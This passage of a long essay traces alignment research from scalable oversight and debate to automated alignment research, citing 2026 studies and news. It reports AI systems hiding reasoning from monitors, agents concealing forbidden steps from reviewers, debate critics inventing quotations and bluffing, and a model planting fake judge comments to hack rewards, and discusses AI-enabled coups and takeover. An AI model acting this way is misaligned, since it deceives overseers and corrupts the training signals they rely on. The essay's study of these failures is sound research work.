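Sharing powerful AI makes a coup harder but gives more people the means to attack. One reader of Herd's post noted that anyone with an open model can easily strip out its ethical values, leaving a model that follows orders and is nearly as capable. Ten owners might be few enough to conspire, while 10,000 would almost certainly include someone willing to start a war. One compromise is a small number of very capable AIs, each answerable to many people. The contender, as Dai described it, doesn't work this way, because each AI serves its own user or group.

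The dangers of a human coup and an AI takeover also overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, the plotters will have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

### The balance in late 2026

In some respects the world now looks like the one Christiano had in mind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have public models of roughly similar ability, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Many people use personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, but they don't fully control them, because the company that runs an agent can change or withdraw it. People can keep an open model they have downloaded, but they have to accept a weaker one.

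The gap between companies and the public may be wider than those products suggest. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether it would be safe to release their strongest models. The report, summarized in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results.

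Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, making the strongest systems available only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The companies hold these models back for safety, but in the meantime they have much better AI than everyone else. This is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warned about, although nobody has suggested that either company is planning a coup. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

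The report gives Hubinger's argument some support. Sources described the same two problems in the companies' models: reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards, and models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Competitors that use similar methods seem to be running into similar failures. If no company can align its strongest models, none of the competing AIs will be corrigible.

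It also supports Jedlička's argument. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the public, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

Governments had already tried to coordinate two weeks earlier. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of AI companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists its main commitments:

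- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for assessing risks, including malicious use and loss of control, and publish the results that aren't sensitive.
- They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to interrupt their models.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

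Early warnings and ways to interrupt a model would help defenders most, and outside evaluators might discover a flaw that several companies share. But none of these commitments limits who may run a powerful AI, guarantees anyone access to one, or relieves the pressure to automate. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

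Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the countries that signed. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries aren't on the list. China isn't either, so the agreement lacks both the US and China, where most of the leading developers are based, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed.

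## How the goal changed when the work turned to scalable oversight

Christiano wanted amplification and debate to produce an agent that could compete with others. Researchers now usually discuss both methods as part of scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. The techniques have changed less than their purpose. Many researchers working on them now want an AI that does safety research inside the company that built it, and such an AI doesn't have to win customers or defeat a rival.

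### From too little time to too little understanding

The term "scalable oversight" dates from 2016, when it described the problem of training a system whose work takes too long to evaluate fully every time. In the original example, a robot cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of careful inspection, but nobody can spend that long on every practice run. The robot has to learn from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. One suggested remedy, much like Christiano's occasional checks, was to reveal the true reward in a small fraction of the trials and still judge the robot on all of them.

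The owner in this example judges well but has too little time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper by Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and his co-authors, deals with tasks that people can't judge without help. In their method, a model learns from a user's feedback which results to reward, and an agent then learns to earn those rewards. Agents that have mastered easier tasks this way help the user judge the next agent. If the next agent writes fantasy novels, the earlier ones might summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, so the user doesn't have to read every draft. Leike and his co-authors regarded this "recursive reward modeling" as a form of amplification that uses learned rewards instead of imitation.

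One of their aims was still to make aligned agents competitive, costing no more and performing no worse than unaligned ones, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. But they wrote that they weren't trying to solve every safety problem. They wanted a "minimal viable product" that would be good enough in practice, and Leike later based a strategy on that idea.

Christiano said in 2023 that he preferred to have people judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, whereas he thought Leike saw a larger role for judging results. Judging proposals wastes anything the AI knows about an action's consequences that its overseers don't. Judging results makes use of that knowledge, but a capable AI might then get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or of its own computers. The 2018 paper reproduces a mild example of an agent exploiting its reward. When researchers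 stopped updating the reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it, the agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

### Trying it on language models

Leike and Christiano went on to manage the OpenAI team that produced *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which tested task-splitting on entire novels. A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarized them. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. People gave feedback at every level, but above the lowest level they saw only the summaries from the level below. If they had needed to read the whole book first, each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

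The finished summaries were sensible, and for about 5 percent of the books they matched human ones in quality. They often left out important details or missed the broader context, much as the judges in Ought's film-review experiment missed evidence scattered across a text. The program always split a book in the same mechanical way, so nobody had to work out how to divide a hard question, the skill amplification depends on most.

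The next step was to have models point out flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models both to answer questions about a text and to criticize the answers. In one example, the model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. People who saw such criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked without them.

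Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, then gave the field a definition and a standard test. They defined scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that stays reliable after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Cotra had proposed the test, called sandwiching, a year earlier. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but not as well as experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, although its training data includes a great deal of outdated research and amateur opinion along with the good material.

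Bowman and colleagues' first experiment was simpler. People chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering specialized exam questions, or questions about a story they had only five minutes to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group who had done better than the model without help. The experiment therefore showed that this kind of test can be run, but it provided very little evidence about whether oversight works.

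That paper lists debate and amplification among the techniques to try. A technique passes if non-experts can use it to get trustworthy answers, however slow or expensive it is, so it could pass and still be too far behind its rivals to compete.

### Knowledge that no decomposition reaches

Christiano had meanwhile become interested in a different problem, which was that a model may learn things nobody can check. In 2020 he called such knowledge "inaccessible" and argued that advanced AI would acquire a lot of it. For example, anyone can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say next, so training can reward good ones. To make them, the model may have to work out what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts. Similarly, an experienced programmer may sense that some piece of code will be hard to maintain. That sense comes from thousands of half-remembered cases,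 and the programmer may have no better argument for it than a good track record.

For this reason he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment alone. However many sub-questions people ask, a powerful model will eventually rely on knowledge that none of the answers contain, and the distilled agent will never learn it. He thought this could also make aligned AI less competitive. An AI that only maximizes paperclips can use everything it knows about which technologies will turn out to be valuable, while an aligned AI with the same knowledge will make worse choices if it can't connect that knowledge with what its users want. One reviewer of the idea was even more pessimistic and expected any method of unlocking this knowledge to reduce performance or create a new weakness.

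By then Christiano had left OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a planner like Christiano's benchmark, which can seem to succeed by tampering with its cameras. The model that predicts what the cameras will show uses information about the tampering to make its predictions, and the problem is to get the model to report that information.

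Training the model to answer questions doesn't obviously help. It could learn to report what it knows or what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the right answer whenever people can check, and they differ only when the cameras show something false. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In a conversation with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano explained how this fits into a plan for oversight. He imagined one network with two parts, a planner that plans actions and a supervisor that answers questions to help people evaluate the plans. Both parts would get the same data. Alfour asked what would happen if the planner used an outside tool, such as a calculator. Christiano said the supervisor would get the calculator's output too, and could mark the plan down beforehand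 if using the calculator looked risky. He was working on cases where the planner understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

Saunders and colleagues had measured something like this gap a few months earlier by comparing how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. Larger models were better at criticizing their own answers, but there was no clear sign that their explanations were catching up with their ability to spot bad answers. The models seemed to detect flaws that they couldn't or didn't describe. The answers were ordinary summaries of short texts, so the gap may be much wider for a plan that no person understands.

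### An AI that does the rest of the work

Leike drew a different conclusion from the same limits. If no known method can oversee an arbitrarily powerful AI, researchers could aim for one that oversees an AI about as good as they are, and have that AI find the next method. In 2022 he called this a minimum viable product for alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to pursue the idea by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

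Seven months earlier, Christiano had told Alfour that he expected AI companies to put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI's promise seemed to support Christiano's forecast, but the company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the work there.

Leike had expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align the automated researcher, because it would provide very precise training signals. He also planned to use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), adversarial testing, and models' ability to apply what they learn on easy problems to hard ones. Obfuscated arguments didn't worry him much. He thought there had never been good reason to believe amplification or debate would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect the problem to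 hinder alignment research for a while. Christiano agreed that there was little sign of it being a practical obstacle for modestly superhuman systems.

In the same exchange, Leike relaxed the contender's strictest requirement. He expected that closely supervising each step of an AI's work would make the AI somewhat less competitive. He thought a moderate loss wouldn't matter much for automated alignment research, because an AI doing that research doesn't have to compete in a market.

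Dai, whose success stories had included both kinds of AI, asked whether companies shouldn't have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years. He pointed out that if the approach failed, they would have an unaligned AI of that ability, or be very close to it.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the plan. If people can build an aligned superintelligence themselves, they can also build an aligned AI researcher, which should be no harder. They may be able to build the researcher but not the superintelligence, so the plan could succeed where human effort alone would fail. It may also be the only plan fast enough. AI can speed up the development of more capable AI, and if slow and scarce humans still have to do all the safety work, Carlsmith thinks they will probably run out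 of time.

He considers three main ways the plan could fail. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, the AIs might deliberately sabotage or withhold their work, or companies might not give the project enough time and computing power. The first problem is much more serious for some kinds of research than for others. People can easily see whether a number went up, and scientists have a decent record of judging experiments and proofs. Their record is much worse on questions that can be settled only by thinking, as in philosophy, and some alignment research is like that.

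Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve scalable oversight and the other tools for judging the rest. He doubts that those tools will always be enough, and finds it hard to imagine average online workers correctly judging new research in string theory, whatever help they had. Overall, he thinks the plan has "a real shot".

### Anthropic's automated researchers

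Anthropic tried the easier half of this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study it published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten familiar kinds of bad behaviour to fix in small language models, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel:

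1. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, searched the web and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method. The paper was final before any results came in, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasoning afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected it if it broke the rules, for instance by copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.
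5. The score went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could see, and the agent started again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

Each test was scored by how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score the method closed. A model that rose from 0.5 to 0.8 out of 1 had closed 60 percent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For 80, 80 and 10 percent, the ordinary average is 57 percent and the geometric mean is 40. A method that noticeably damaged the model's general ability was disqualified.

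The best methods covered 96 percent of the distance for reward hacking, 82 percent for deception and 26 percent for sycophancy, with the other seven in between. They also helped on a test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips they trained on, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Perhaps more surprisingly, starting the agents with a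 human idea made no difference.

Agents cheated in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 recorded attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, or by hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts, but any cheating they did not detect remains in the results.

In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 did the research and trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the finished model on the same ten problems. These scores fall far short of showing that the model was aligned overall.

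Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they could use a benchmark to tell whether a fix worked. They left out research that is hard to supervise, giving scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as examples. So the agents have become good at the part of alignment research where people least need new methods of oversight.

### Research that only looks right

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harder part could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Its co-authors include Irving and Pfau, who helped to develop debate.

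They picture a series of AI agents in which each generation helps to establish that the next isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. People would release the next agent based on an overall safety assessment, a single probability drawn from all the research. The reasoning has the same structure as Cotra's induction for amplification, where one bad step can spoil everything after it, but the bad step here could be an honest mistake in a report rather than a misaligned model.

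Bowkis and colleagues think two of the necessary judgments are especially difficult. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and decide how well the results apply to the powerful AI. They also have to combine many results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the chance that an agent is scheming starts at 50 percent, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly 50 times as high, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

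Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be worse in this respect for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AIs make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
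- Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.
- There will be far more research to check, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. But an error in a safety assessment may be found only after the company has released a dangerous AI.

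Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods don't solve this. A debate narrows a dispute to one step that the judge can check, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and its weakness may not be in any single step. Some parts will also still need expert judgment, on which experts disagree. Among other things, they suggest having agents distil a large body of research into a few new, highly informative experiments that people can check properly.

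Their argument shows that safety claims can be confident and false, but not how common such claims would be. The argument is strongest against full automation. People who use AI mainly to run experiments and make the final judgments themselves avoid some of these errors, but lose much of the speed that made the plan attractive.

### Seeking confidence before training

In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others announced Sequent, a nonprofit that tries to address this. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Sequent hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

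Sequent's founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. They want reasons for confidence by then, ideally a proof that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Sequent doesn't expect to produce one for them. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

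This is also why debate needs a theory of learning. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is useless if training never finds that strategy.

Sequent plans to automate much of its own research and to use mathematics, alongside experiments, as a second check for mistakes. If experiments and proofs each miss a tenth of the false results, and they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. That independence is doubtful, since the same kind of model might write the proof and run the experiment.

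The founders admit they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that automation may not work in time. They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because it will be easier to speak out if they find only obstacles.

### The research assistant replaces the contender

Of the five stories in Dai's list, this work now fits the research assistant best. Unlike the contender, the research assistant can be somewhat inefficient, and its owners can keep it to themselves, but they need to start with a small lead.

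Inefficiency matters less when AIs are used for safety research than when they have to compete with rivals, where an AI half as fast would probably lose. If a company is three months ahead and its AIs do safety research ten times as fast as people, its lead is worth two and a half years of human work. If careful oversight makes the AIs half as fast, the lead is still worth 15 months.

But the new plan needs a company that has a lead and is willing to use it up on safety work. The leading companies are close together, and each can use its AIs to build more capable ones. If they all do so at the same pace, none gets further ahead, and a company that moves its AIs to safety work may fall behind. The earlier goal of an aligned AI that could compete appealed to people who didn't want to depend on any particular company winning, and the new plan gives up that advantage.

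The new plan also leaves open what happens after the research succeeds. Dai described the research assistant as a step towards one of the other stories. If the AIs it helps to design are deployed in a competitive world, they will still have to meet the contender's standard. The plan postpones the comparison with the unaligned benchmark, in the hope that better researchers will be able to deal with it later.

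Christiano's idea of what an aligned AI should try to do has survived better. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This is close to Christiano's example of an assistant who tries their best to do what their employer wants. But OpenAI sets firm limits on this faithfulness, so its models answer to the company as well as to their users.

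### Do AI companies use these methods?

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They made this claim in a single sentence and didn't cite a survey.

Companies probably don't use complete protocols such as debate. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic still describe scalable oversight as a research task, and a particularly hard one. But companies do use AI to supervise AI in a looser sense. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was starting to give its human trainers criticisms written by a model, a method Saunders and colleagues had tested two years earlier. OpenAI now also uses automated investigators to read its agents' actions. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so a lack of documents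 about a method is only weak evidence that they don't use it.

Research on scalable oversight prepares for AI work that is too difficult for people to understand, but Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned that the amount of work could overwhelm people long before that. They quote an Anthropic employee who has days when "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher who says there is no choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one wrote.

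A person who relies on copies of a model to understand that model's work is doing a kind of amplification, but without a plan for splitting up the questions or a check for blind spots the copies share.

As a remedy, they propose that an independent auditor pick an important piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, development that depended on the research would stop until they could. These audits would give overseers a reason to keep understanding what they approve, but would also slow down any company that adopted them alone.

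## What experiments show about overseeing stronger models

If aligned AI is to compete, a model trained under oversight has to be about as capable as one built from the same resources without it, and it also has to behave better. Most experiments measure something narrower. They address three questions:

- Does a debate help a weaker judge recognize the right answer?
- What does a model learn when a weaker judge or teacher supplies its training signal?
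- How quickly does oversight get worse as the overseer falls further behind?

Only the second question has much to do with competitiveness, because researchers can train the same starting model in several ways and compare the results.

### Helping a judge decide

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback. The consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that human judges in an early experiment often chose the wrong answer because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out that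 evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 with different results. Akbir Khan and his co-authors had AIs debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Zachary Kenton and his co-authors also tested tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found that debate wasn't reliably better on these than letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges facts they couldn't see, which doesn't help a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

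Carro and colleagues ran an experiment in which 507 people and eight AI models judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In one debate, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only paid for exploratory research. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft.

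| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The result for people is encouraging but weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so these judges may have ended up no better than guessing. They had also started unusually low, possibly by chance, so part of the rise may be a return to a more typical score.

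Judges who had read a debate were right 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, compared with 61 percent overall. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but they made up just 28 percent of the total, so each one would take between three and four debates on average.

The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, which left them little to learn from a debate. Their results therefore don't show that AI judges would fail on questions that are new to them. The experiment also found a problem with panels of AI judges that share a model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and one disagreed with the other two, the lone judge gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong one only 18 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the lone judge gave up a correct answer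 19 percent of the time and a wrong one 26 percent of the time. Using several copies of one judge is a poor safeguard, for much the same reason that voting among copies does little for amplification.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AIs cooperate instead of competing in a debate. The AIs start with different answers and look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can adopt the other's answer. The judge then checks what they agreed on, or chooses between them if they still disagree. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for ordinary debate.

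A made-up example shows why this can help a weak judge. Suppose the judge picks the right side 55 percent of the time when the AIs disagree. If the AIs agree on the truth in 50 percent of cases, agree on a falsehood in 20 percent and stay divided in the other 30 percent, a judge who accepts their agreements is right in 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 66.5 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent in an ordinary debate, where the two sides never agree.

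Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest and consider only questions on which at least one AI starts with the right answer. Two AIs trying to mislead the judge could agree on a falsehood. The method looks useful for pooling the knowledge of honest experts, but unlike debate, it has no opponent whose job is to expose a lie.

### Rewarding the right answers

A judge who approves a wrong answer during training teaches the model to give more like it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how accurate a weak judge's rewards would be, without training any model. A strong model wrote a program or answered an abstract logic puzzle, then defended its answer to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic also gave its opinion and was free to agree with the strong model.

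Their measure, macro-F1, weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
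| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The two small differences are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers barely more often.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just reporting that the critic disagreed. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. Their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability. This is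 worrying because debate is meant to keep working after models surpass their judges.

A single criticism produced nearly all the improvement. Leaving out the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference, so a developer who only wants better labels may not need long debates.

### What training does to the debaters

A judge who is fairly accurate at first may become less accurate once a model is trained to win the judge's approval. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, for example by sounding more certain.

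Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this with a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the answers that a weaker judge liked best. On programming problems, the more strongly they selected for the judge's approval, the less accurate the selected answers were. Adding a critic removed this effect.

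Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the case for debate, which is supposed to work because both sides keep improving. But the experiment covered only 28 questions, partly because generating the material for each one cost about $500. Arcadia Alignment also suggested that a stronger critic might start to matter only under heavier selection, once the answers had begun to fool an ordinary critic.

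Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on reading comprehension questions where the researchers told each debater what to argue.

In 2026 Wells and co-authors let the model choose its own answer. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with one copy proposing a solution and another criticizing it before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but Carro and colleagues note that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The critic condemned both right and wrong solutions in such strong language that the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no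 longer reply.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result at Google DeepMind. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Their co-authors include Shah, who had doubted that amplification could be made robust, and Brown-Cohen, who worked on the debate proofs. They point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and co-authors limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. They trained the model in three ways:

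- With AI feedback, Alice writes a solution, and the judge's approval is her reward.
- With debate, Bob criticizes her solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
- With true answers, a program rewards Alice if her final answer is correct.

Alice and Bob are the same network with different instructions. These are the highest accuracies each method reached on problems the model hadn't trained on:

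| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI feedback | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate and AI feedback differed more after accuracy peaked. With AI feedback, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that looked as if they came from the judge or Bob, and 60 percent of the way through training she did this almost every time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, her accuracy stayed close to its highest level. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

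This debate experiment comes closest to testing competitiveness. In mathematics, where a rival model can train on true answers, the debate-trained model scores 2.6 points lower. On tasks with no answer key, the rival might have nothing better than AI feedback, in which case the debate-trained model would be ahead. It is unclear whether that lead would hold outside mathematics, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

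Debate was also slower to train. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. Half of each batch trained Bob, so Alice needed about twice as many batches to practise on the same number of solutions.

The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she followed the instruction, and once wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. But honest solutions won more often, and she eventually became about as accurate as a model without that instruction. This is a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned and has reason to hide.

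### A critic that learns to bluff

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. In early trials with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge, unless developers restrict them. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which solved this problem but left him little room to explain a subtle mistake.

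One version of Bob's instructions told him to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. He soon stopped, because his reward depended on defeating Alice, and learned to complain about skipped steps and ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy to almost what it was with the normal judge, although her replies used capital letters and accusations too.

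So even when debate makes the solutions more accurate, it can teach the critic to deceive. Since Alice and Bob share a network, the model people eventually use has been trained in both roles. Nobody knows yet whether the deception learned in Bob's role would carry over to the model's other work.

Another test bears on the claim behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade. In either case, a critic who knows the truth still has to convince the judge, and better debaters may not help much with that.

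Unlike Arcadia Alignment, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because full training gives Alice many more chances to find what a particular critic misses. But the test with fixed critics was preliminary, so it doesn't settle how much an improving opponent adds.

They also found a reason to expect reward hacking to spread. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model learned less mathematics that it could apply to new problems, but its ability to please the judge carried over much better. This may be because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. Training on a few tasks with exploitable judges might therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

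### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization gives the supervisor no help at all. A strong model learns directly from a weaker model's imperfect labels, and researchers see whether it can do better than its teacher. Leike co-wrote the original study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lays out the standard test:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
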